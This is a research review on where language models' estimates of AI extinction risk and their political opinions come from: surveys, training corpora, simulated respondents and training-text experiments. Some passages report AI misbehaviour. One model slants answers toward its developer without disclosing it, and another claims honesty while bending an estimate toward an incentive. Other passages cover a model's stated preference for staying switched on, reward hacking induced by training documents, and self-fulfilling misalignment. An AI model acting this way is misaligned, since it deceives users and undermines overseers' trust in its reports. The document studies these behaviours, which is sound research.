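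Betley and colleagues tested for hidden biases by changing one irrelevant detail in a question. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly failed to tell the user that the company had affected its answer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The same method would work for estimates of extinction risk. A researcher could ask for the risk from advanced AI "built by Anthropic" or "built by OpenAI" and check whether each company's models give lower estimates for their own developer.

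### Where the 10% comes from

The 10% figure is consistent with too many possible sources to confirm Kauk's suspicion that it reflects both human writing and post-training. It lies between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, and it equals their median for the separate question about loss of control. It is also at the bottom of Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10% to 20% and below Elon Musk's upper figure of 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A model could also have learned that 10% is a customary round number for an unlikely but serious danger. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports. If he is right, the models may have converged on a number that nobody had good grounds for.

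The models' explanations reveal little about where their numbers come from. Kauk searched them for words such as "survey", "researchers" and "experts" and found at least one in 18% of answers. That count can include an answer that says "experts disagree" but takes its number from somewhere else, and it can miss one that relies on a survey without mentioning it. In Opper's debate about AI ending humanity, five of the six models cited expert surveys, but they had been reading each other's arguments.

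Models can also describe their own reasoning wrongly. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate how many spots all living giraffes have, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and gradually revised its estimate down to 36 million, while saying its answer was honest. So when a model explains its estimate of AI risk without mentioning a survey, that is only weak evidence that no survey influenced the estimate.

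Models can also report surveys inaccurately. Grok 4's answer to Opper gave the 2023 survey's median as 10% and its range as roughly 2% to 30%. Only one of the survey's three extinction questions had a median of 10%, and researchers' answers to the broadest question varied much more than that range suggests. Errors like this could produce the pattern Kauk found, in which models reproduce a typical human answer but lose most of the disagreement around it.

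Models can't just be repeating a single published figure, because then cheap and expensive models would give the same number. Larger models might have memorized more of the high estimates, or they might be reasoning further from the same starting point. Opper's two large polls suggest that published figures still matter. Both asked about the same outcome, but when the prompt ruled out expert estimates, the typical answer rose slightly and the spread became enormous. The demand for a mathematical model could also have caused this, since small changes to several invented inputs multiply into a large change in the result.

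The models' estimates also do not simply match those of the people most interested in AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of Kauk's question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. If people like them wrote most of the text about AI risk and models repeated the average, the models' estimates should have been far higher than 10%. Either the text contains many lower estimates, or models give extra weight to published surveys, or post-training lowers the models' estimates.

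In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a higher median probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction from AI in general, which is inconsistent because the general case includes the specific one. An easy follow-up is to ask models the two questions in separate conversations. If they also give loss of control the higher probability, they are probably imitating people, either by recalling the published medians or by sharing the habits of judgement behind them.

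## Whether models can reproduce what surveyed people think about AI

Poll results are also on the web, so a model could learn the views of people who don't write about AI online. To test this, researchers describe a real survey respondent to the model (age, job, country and so on), ask it to answer the survey's questions as that person, and repeat this for the whole sample. They then compare the distribution of simulated answers with the real one.

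Two papers from 2023 started this work. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues) showed that a model given demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues), however, found that the opinions models state match those of some US demographic groups better than others. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that much of the later research reported how accurate the models were without checking whether a table of averages would have done as well. Recent studies have added such checks, and one team finalized its predictions before the survey took place.

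A model that passed the test could reproduce what people think, but its own stated view could still be different. Models' own estimates of AI risk vary much less than researchers' do, yet a model that gives 10% as its own estimate might accurately imitate a wide range of people.

### Measuring the errors

Let Y be the real answers and Ỹ the simulated ones. Three measures cover the average, the spread and the differences between groups:

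bias = mean(Ỹ) − mean(Y)

spread ratio = SD(Ỹ) / SD(Y)

group ratio = SD(simulated group means) / SD(real group means)

SD is the standard deviation. A perfect simulation has a bias of 0 and ratios of 1.

Suppose two programmers rate AI 2 and 4 on a four-point scale, and two cleaners rate it 1 and 3. One model answers 3 for both programmers and 2 for both cleaners. Its bias is 0 and its group ratio is 1, but its spread ratio is only 0.45 because its answers don't vary within each job. Another model answers 4 for both programmers and 1 for both cleaners. Its bias is also 0, but its group ratio is 3 because its average answers for the two jobs are three points apart, while the people's averages are one point apart.

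### Europeans' attitudes to AI at work

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) ran the most detailed test on opinions about AI in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*. They used a Eurobarometer survey on AI and the future of work, which interviewers carried out in all 27 EU countries in spring 2024, and kept only respondents aged 18 to 65 who had not retired. They combined 18 questions into three scores from 1 to 4, where higher is more favourable to AI. The "general" score covers broad opinions of AI and recent digital technology, the "effects" score covers how people expect these to change working life, and the "use" score covers specific practices such as recruitment, monitoring and automated dismissal. The main samples had 12,583 people for the effects and use scores and 10,935 for the general score.

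Four language models received a profile of each respondent. It included occupation, education, financial difficulties, trust in institutions and exposure to AI at work, but none of the answers the models had to predict. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained four statistical models on the real answers and had them predict the scores of people left out of training. The most accurate was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

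| Predictor | General: bias | General: spread ratio | General: group ratio (education) | Use: bias | Use: spread ratio | Use: group ratio (education) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 1.06 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | 0.85 | 1.80 | −0.27 | 0.81 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.01 | 0.78 | 1.49 | −0.33 | 0.55 | 2.00 |
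| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.18 | 1.33 | 3.36 | −0.69 | 0.56 | 2.82 |

On general attitudes, GPT and Gemini matched the average almost exactly and kept most of the spread in answers. On specific workplace uses, the most concrete questions, all four language models overstated Europeans' hostility to AI. On AI's effects, the errors ranged from 0.15 points too favourable (Gemini) to 0.42 points too unfavourable (Grok).

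The language models mostly put age and education groups in the right order on general attitudes and effects, but exaggerated the differences between them. They did worse on countries, where the correlation between real and simulated national averages ranged from 0.73 for Gemini on general attitudes down to 0.19 for GPT and Grok on use.

The random forest also predicted individuals better. Its correlation with people's real general scores was 0.52, against 0.37 to 0.40 for the language models. That is no surprise, because it had learned from thousands of real answers to the same questions. Yet it lost half the spread, for a reason that also affects how to read the language models' results. If X is the profile, then

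Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first term is variation between people with different profiles, and the second is variation among people who share a profile. A statistical model that predicts the average answer for each profile leaves out the second term.

The forest's correlation implies that the profiles account for about 27% of the variation in general attitudes (0.52 squared). If profiles explain no more than that, a stand-in that drew each answer at random from the real answers of people with the same profile would reproduce the whole distribution, yet its correlation with individual respondents would be only about 0.27. The language models' weak individual predictions are therefore a poor reason to reject them as a way to estimate public opinion, and their bias on workplace uses and exaggerated group differences are better reasons.

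D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about using simulated samples for purposes such as testing a questionnaire. Researchers would still have to survey Europeans to find out whether they accept automated dismissal.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

Chen and colleagues found the same exaggeration in surveys that were not about AI. They tested two Claude models and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Their simplest comparison was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The language models at best matched the table's accuracy on the US questions, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international ones.

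They also measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. For two groups of equal size, the gap between their average answers would be about a quarter of a standard deviation among real people and about 1.6 standard deviations in the simulation (twice the square root of each share). The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters.

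If a model treated opinions on AI this way, it could report a deep partisan split over AI risk where people hardly differ by party.

Pew Research Center, which runs large surveys of the US public, tested simulated respondents called "digital twins", each of which copies one real person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A simulation with both of these errors can make a group appear to share one opinion when its members disagree.

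### Prediction or recall

A model could also do well by remembering published results. It could then tell a user what an old poll found, but this would help little with a question that pollsters have not yet asked. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that a digital-twin system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Familiar questions may also be easier for reasons other than recall. Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

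*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared a public survey dataset about automated driving with an unpublished one about light electric vehicles. Three language models received some of a person's answers, rather than a demographic profile, and had to fill in the rest. A simple comparison method turned each possible answer into a sentence and chose the one closest in meaning to something the person had already said. This works because people tend to answer similar questions similarly.

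The language models always beat this method on automated driving. On light electric vehicles, they did no better than the method when given only a fifth of each person's answers. The models may have done better on automated driving because they recalled the public dataset, or because they had been trained on more research about the topic, which many more studies cover. This is a reason not to judge models by public surveys alone.

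Researchers can rule out recall by having a model make its predictions before anyone answers the survey. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this with an annual survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, each with answers to 258 questions, and had it answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered the predictions in July 2026, and 1,161 residents then answered the real survey.

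The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers. The model's median error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some errors were much larger. For example, it predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, when 37.5% had.

So the model had information about these people that it could not have copied from the results. The lookup table and the random forest outperformed it, but both need real answers to the question being predicted. When nobody has asked the question yet, a language model may predict the answers better.

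The model was much worse at predicting disagreement. The simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the real ones, and the model did not reliably predict which questions would divide people most (rank correlation 0.31). This is a serious weakness on AI risk, where web text may differ from surveys mainly because it underrepresents people with moderate views.

None of these studies asked simulated respondents about human extinction. Pollsters now often ask whether AI is advancing too quickly, so a model may have been trained on enough results to get the average answer about right. It has far fewer surveys to draw on when estimating how likely a nurse or a cleaner thinks extinction is.

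### Missing voices, post-training or misuse of the profile

A simulated survey can fail because the corpus contains too little writing by some kinds of people, because post-training has narrowed the model's answers, or because the model uses the profile poorly. All three can produce similar errors, so the studies can't fully separate them.

A model may exaggerate group differences because it gives too much weight to a detail in the profile, such as the respondent being conservative, or because of the posts it learned from. Törnberg found that people with the strongest partisan feelings post about politics most often. A model that learned what conservatives think from their posts would have learned from unusually partisan conservatives, and would exaggerate the gap even if it used the profile perfectly.

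Pew's finding about Republicans is harder to explain by who wrote the text, because Republicans had a slight lead in political posts on Twitter by 2024. A corpus with a lot of older text could still underrepresent them, and post-training could distort how a model represents their opinions whatever the corpus contained.

Too little spread in the models' answers also has more than one possible cause. Post-training could produce it, but so could a tendency to give the most typical answer for each profile, which would leave out the same variation as the random forest does. Randomness in word choice is a less likely cause, because D'Ecclesiis and colleagues reran GPT, Gemini and Grok with less and with more of it, and the results hardly changed. Models also differed widely on identical profiles, so a narrow spread isn't inevitable. Those differences don't show whether the corpus or post-training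 matters more, because the developers differ in both.

The bias on workplace uses is more informative. A model that ignored the profile and gave everyone a typical answer could still get the average right, so misuse of the profile alone can't easily explain an error that all four models share. Web text about automated dismissal may be mostly critical, or post-training may have made chatbots wary of endorsing it. The Eurobarometer study can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested only finished models.

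Training on real survey answers helps somewhat. Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on earlier Baltimore surveys, which raised the rank correlation for variance from 0.31 to 0.43 or 0.44, depending on the survey year. But fine-tuning both teaches a model about people who don't write online and gives it practice at using profiles, so the result doesn't show whether one or both helped.

A researcher could put each group's true average answer into the prompt to test whether the model exaggerates the gaps between groups because it lacks accurate information about their views or because it misuses the profiles. The exaggeration would disappear only in the first case. Giving the same profiles to an open model such as Olmo 3 before and after its post-training would show how much of the error post-training adds.

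## How closely a model's opinions follow its corpus

Simulated surveys test only finished models, but a few developers have published their training text, so researchers can compare a model's opinions with that text. So far, researchers have made this comparison for party politics, court cases and attitudes to governments.

### Why prediction should carry opinions over

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. For one context c, the average penalty is

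L(c) = −Σ_w p(w | c) · ln q(w | c),

where p(w | c) is how often token w follows c in the corpus and q(w | c) is the model's probability for it. The penalty is lowest when q equals p. If "the danger from AI is" continued with "real" in 70% of cases and "exaggerated" in 30%, an ideal base model would give those two words probabilities of 70% and 30%.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that "I don't have time" is 96 times as common as "I don't have feelings" in the Pile, an older open corpus, and 125 times as common in Dolma, the Allen Institute's corpus. A base model continuing "I don't have" should therefore be much more likely to produce "time" than "feelings".

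An opinion has no fixed wording, and most prompts don't appear in the corpus. The model has to generalise from similar text, so its stated opinions can differ from those in the corpus in several ways.

One is that the prompt is a clue to who is speaking. If k stands for a kind of speaker, then

q(answer | prompt) = Σ_k Pr(k | prompt) · Pr(answer | k, prompt).

In the earlier invented example, moderates wrote 23% of the web text, and the mean estimate in the text was 20%. If a prompt worded like a survey question is five times as likely to appear in moderates' writing as in anyone else's, an ideal model given that prompt would assign a 60% probability to the writer being a moderate. Its mean estimate would then fall to about 14%, even though the corpus is the same.

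Repetition also matters, because a model may learn to recite an essay if the developer fails to remove the copies.

Models may learn who holds a view as well as the view itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on short replies that a person with a particular belief might give to questions such as "What went through your mind?" Every model also shifted towards that belief on kinds of question that were not in the training data, although at most 3.6% of the training replies touched on them. Posts by people who fear AI could teach a model other opinions those people tend to hold, and their posts on other subjects could affect its answers about AI. The effect is probably weaker in pretraining, which mixes text from a vast number of people.

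### Counting political documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues make the most detailed comparison of corpora and models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (first posted in September 2025 and since revised). They chose three models whose corpora do not overlap: Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). For Olmo 3, they could also examine the midtraining and post-training text.

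The researchers drew random samples from each collection, excluding code, mathematics and non-English documents. Two language models then classified every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting non-political text as neutral.

| Collection | Used for | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
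| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere, and by the most in the post-training text, which contains the least politics.

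These ratios are less certain than they look. When Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on news articles that people had labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may have undercounted the left. It could also have overcounted the left by mislabelling neutral documents, which made up 39% of that test but around 94% or more of each collection. If the classifier wrongly called 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents left-leaning, those mistakes would be about half of all the left-leaning documents it counted.

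As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the political documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents they could match. But their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so even a corpus with the same number of documents from every outlet would have been 79% left-leaning by this measure. The check confirms that the corpora contain more text from left-leaning outlets, but most of the imbalance reflects the makeup of the list.

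### From documents to a correlation

Ceron and colleagues then measured stances on eight policy issues, such as restricting migration, expanding the welfare state and protecting the environment. For the models, they used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They put each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal, combined each version with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination. That makes 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement. Model m's stance on policy p is

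stance(p, m) = (1 / |J_p|) · Σ_{j ∈ J_p} a_{p,j} · r_{m,j}.

J_p is the set of statements about the policy that the model answered, and r_{m,j} is the model's average response to statement j, from −1 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees). a_{p,j} is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it.

GPT-5.4 mini classified documents in the corpus by whether they supported or opposed each policy. The corpus's stance on a policy is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support it and O is the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, giving a stance of 0.59.

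Each comparison then has eight points, one per issue, with the corpus's stance on one axis and the model's on the other.

| Model | Text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Answer pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
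| Olmo 3 final | Answer pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | Pretraining | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | Pretraining | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Ceron and colleagues emphasise the average of the seven rows, which is 0.88. Five rows come from Olmo 3, and three of those compare a later version of the model with its post-training text, so those three are not direct evidence about the web. Comparing only each family's base model with its pretraining corpus gives an average of 0.82. Pythia's result is the weakest and could be due to chance, perhaps because the model gave so many invalid answers.

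### How much the correlation supports

Ceron and colleagues describe most of the intervals as tight, but with eight issues they can't be. The usual way to calculate one is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3) for n points. With r = 0.88 and n = 8, z is 1.38 and its 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 2.25. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.46 and 0.98. Squaring these numbers shows that the corpus's stances could account for a fifth of the variation in the model's stances or for nearly all of it. The 2,160 answers per statement make each point more precise but do not add any points.

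A high correlation also doesn't mean that the model's stances equal the corpus's. If a corpus has stances of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 on three policies, and a model has stances of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the model's stance on the third policy is in favor and the corpus's is against. For AI risk, a correlation across issues could show that a model expresses the most concern about the same issues as the corpus, but not whether it expresses as much concern overall.

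Another difficulty is that the corpora resemble each other. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If A correlates with B at r₁ and B with C at r₂, the correlation between A and C must lie within

r₁ · r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Falcon2's answers must therefore correlate at roughly 0.84 to 0.91 with the Pile, which is not its corpus. The comparison can't show that a model follows its own corpus rather than a pattern common to most English text. This limitation matters a lot to a developer who hopes to change a model's opinions by choosing a different corpus, and less to someone who wants to know whether the web as a whole influences models.

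The labels could create some of the correlation too. On 200 documents with human labels, GPT-5.4 mini's average precision was 78%, so roughly that share of its labels were right. Random mistakes would weaken the correlation, but mistakes that the labelling model shares with the tested models would strengthen it. Suppose language models tend to read a balanced article on climate as supporting climate protection, and also tend to agree with statements in favour of it. The corpus and the model would then appear to match partly because similar systems produced both the labels and the answers. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that naming a party changed how models labelled a political statement, even for centre-left and centre-right parties, where human labellers had shown no bias.

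A model's opinions and its corpus might also lean the same way because of a common cause. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that reward models, which score answers during post-training, scored left-leaning statements higher even after being trained to prefer true ones. Differences in style did not explain most of this. Training for accuracy might therefore move a model's opinions in the same direction as the corpus without the model copying how often people express those opinions. This explanation is more plausible for the finished Olmo 3 than for the base models, which had not been through post-training. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations associative rather than causal.

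### Whether a left-leaning corpus shows self-selection

In Dolma 3, 64% of the documents with a political leaning are left-leaning. That would be evidence of self-selection only if fewer than 64% of the relevant people held such views, and Ceron and colleagues did not compare the corpus with a survey. Their labels also count support for climate action as left-leaning, although right-wing voters can support it too.

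If the corpus does differ from the public, self-selection is not the only possible explanation. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that training text leans left partly because it reflects a consensus among academics and other experts. The imbalance could then come from the kinds of writing that developers collect, even if experts who write hold the same views as experts who don't. A corpus would be unbalanced in the same way if most of its text on AI risk came from research papers.

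Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used survey responses on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said whether they agreed with the court. The researchers asked eight models the same questions, 30 times per case. They also searched five open corpora for documents with keywords from each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling.

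The models' answers followed the corpora but did not correlate strongly with the surveyed public's answers. This is what one would expect if the gap between survey answers and web text carried over into models. With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.88 would have a much narrower confidence interval, from 0.77 to 0.94.

Only the two OLMo models were trained on the exact corpus that Xu and colleagues searched. For most of the others, the researchers used the closest public substitute. Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models tested. Keyword searches can also return documents that barely address the ruling, such as an article about a botched execution that gives no opinion on whether lethal injection is constitutional. Xu and colleagues checked 80 documents by hand, and the rank correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.68.

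### What happens when the text changes

Changing the training text and measuring how a model's answers change gives better evidence of cause and effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this as part of *State media control influences large language models*, a study of news that governments write or coordinate. A government that publishes in bulk affects a corpus the same way a very prolific writer does, although state media are not self-selected individuals.

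They first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open corpus built from web crawls. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or promoted. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread through other pages. State media can make up an even larger share of web text in smaller languages, up to 17.8% for Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

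Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese. They trained one version on news that the Chinese government had scripted, a second on other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same English post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first version's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two versions' answers also became more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, answers from the version trained on web pages still described China as an autocracy, while answers from the version trained on scripted news described it as a democracy.

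The second version makes this experiment convincing because it separates the effect of the government's message from the effect of training on more Chinese news. The size of the effect elsewhere is harder to predict. A few thousand documents can change a model's opinions substantially when it has been trained on little else in the language, but models are trained on an enormous amount of English text about AI. Waight and colleagues also suspect that state media are influential because they repeat key ideas in nearly the same words. People who write about AI risk are less coordinated, although a few slogans and famous estimates recur.

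The commercial models they tested showed the pattern expected from the experiment. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. On Chinese politics, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they chose each language about equally often. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly there, answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries that found the same pattern.

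*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* warns that a developer's home region influences its training text, its choice of languages and its moderation rules, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing one model's answers in two languages avoids much of this problem, because the developer stays the same. But ordinary people's writing also differs between languages, so state media may not explain the whole gap between the answers.

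Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training and concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training rather than in the corpus. Even if they are right, new text can still change a model's opinions.

In a second experiment, described in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) collected the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions of 52,304 articles. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok, and its political content is further to the right than Wikipedia's. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on one version or the other, then had each copy debate simulated users for five turns and recorded how often it accepted or built on the user's argument.

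After training on Wikipedia, an 8-billion-parameter model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users'. After training on Grokipedia, the difference was −1.2 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the difference was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. These figures measure how models treat other people's arguments, not the opinions they state. The two encyclopedias may differ in style and accuracy as well as politics, but changing the training text still changed how the same model treated the same users.

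### Whether larger models follow the corpus more closely

A larger model can store more detail about its corpus, so its opinions might match it more closely. Or it might be better at working out what kind of answer a question calls for, and so depend less on how common each opinion is in the corpus.

Several studies found stronger leanings in larger models. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide, to a handful of open models. On a scale from 0% at the centre of the German parliament to 100% at its left edge, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9%, those with 32 billion 14%, and larger ones 22%. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) also found that the larger model had stronger political biases in English, and suggests that larger models absorb more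 implicit patterns from their training text. In the study by Waight and colleagues, a language model rated the answer in Chinese as the more favourable one 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

None of these studies compared the models' opinions with counts from their corpora, so a larger model's stronger leaning could either match the text more closely or exaggerate it. Larger models also tend to get different post-training. In the encyclopedia experiment, however, the larger model had a weaker leaning and changed less.

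Kauk found that more expensive models give higher estimates of extinction risk. If the more expensive models are also larger, and larger models follow the corpus more closely, then the typical estimate in the corpus could be above the 13% that the most expensive models give. But better reasoning could also explain the higher estimates.

### The missing count for AI risk

No published study appears to have counted stances on AI risk in a training corpus and compared them with the answers of a model trained on it. Anthis and colleagues describe the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small, and the studies they list analyse newspapers and journals, not training corpora. The nearest figure is from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where a blocklist for text about AI and hostile fictional machines flagged 9.30% of a pretraining corpus. This figure measures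 topic rather than stance, since the blocklist would flag both an essay warning of extinction and one mocking the idea.

The political studies make it likely that a base model's views on AI lean in roughly the same direction as its training text. They can't show which direction that is, and they give little indication of how strongly the model's views lean.

Olmo 3 would allow a direct test. Researchers could find documents about AI's future in its corpus and have people, not language models, label their stances. A random sample of 1,000 relevant documents would give the share that are alarmed to within about three percentage points. The researchers could then compare the documents' stances with the base model's answers to perhaps 30 statements, on subjects from job losses to loss of control, each put in many wordings. A single question about extinction would give only one point of comparison.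 Putting the same statements to a random sample of the public would show whether the model's answers are closer to the views in its corpus or to those of the general public. Repeating the test on a model whose corpus has a different balance of opinion about AI would show whether each model's opinions follow its own corpus.

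## Experiments that change what a model reads about AI

Several teams have trained otherwise similar models on different text about AI and compared the results. Unlike the correlational studies of policy issues, these experiments deal with AI itself. However, they measure models' predictions of how an AI would behave, or the models' own behavior, rather than the views they state on AI risk.

The two could be linked, since a model that expects AIs to deceive people and resist shutdown has a reason to rate the risk as high. Kauk found that almost all models name loss of control as the likeliest cause of an AI catastrophe. Let M be the event that future AIs try to escape human control. Then

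Pr(catastrophe) = Pr(M) · Pr(catastrophe | M) + (1 − Pr(M)) · Pr(catastrophe | not M).

Suppose a model's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 30% if AIs try to escape control and 2% if they don't. If new training text lowered Pr(M), its estimate of the chance that AIs try to escape control, from 30% to 10%, its overall estimate of catastrophe would fall from about 10% to about 5% if its estimates were consistent.

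This link could easily fail. A model might predict good behaviour from the assistant it plays and bad behaviour from other AIs, or it might repeat a published estimate regardless of what it predicts. A story in which an AI considers seizing power and decides against it could improve a model's behaviour while making the danger more prominent in its answers.

### The hypothesis and an early objection

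Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model trained to predict text about AIs with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, asked Turner to make clear that people should still write about such dangers. Turner added a note saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference among trillions of tokens.

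Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, questioned a piece of evidence in Turner's essay. Researchers had traced a model's stated preference for staying switched on to its training text and linked it to a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The next most influential text was about a man dying of thirst who encounters a snake. A model could therefore learn about self-preservation from stories about people, even if nobody had written about a dangerous AI.

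The main objection came from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, before anyone had published a controlled pretraining test. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training affects a model's values much more than pretraining does. For example, Anthropic's chatbot Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, which few people who write online care about as much. The group expects post-training to matter even more as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning on hard problems.

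In an experiment that AI Futures Project also discusses, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. This version cheated more than one trained on documents saying that Claude never reward hacks. But every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

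The group also argues that any one essay is too small a part of what a model reads to matter much. This is a good reason for an individual author not to worry, but it doesn't show that all the text about dangerous AI combined has little effect.

### Pretraining with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the combined effect by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtraining them on 50 billion more. One model got ordinary text, and another got text filtered to remove nearly all discussion of AI. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose misaligned actions in one model's documents and aligned actions in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction,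 and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

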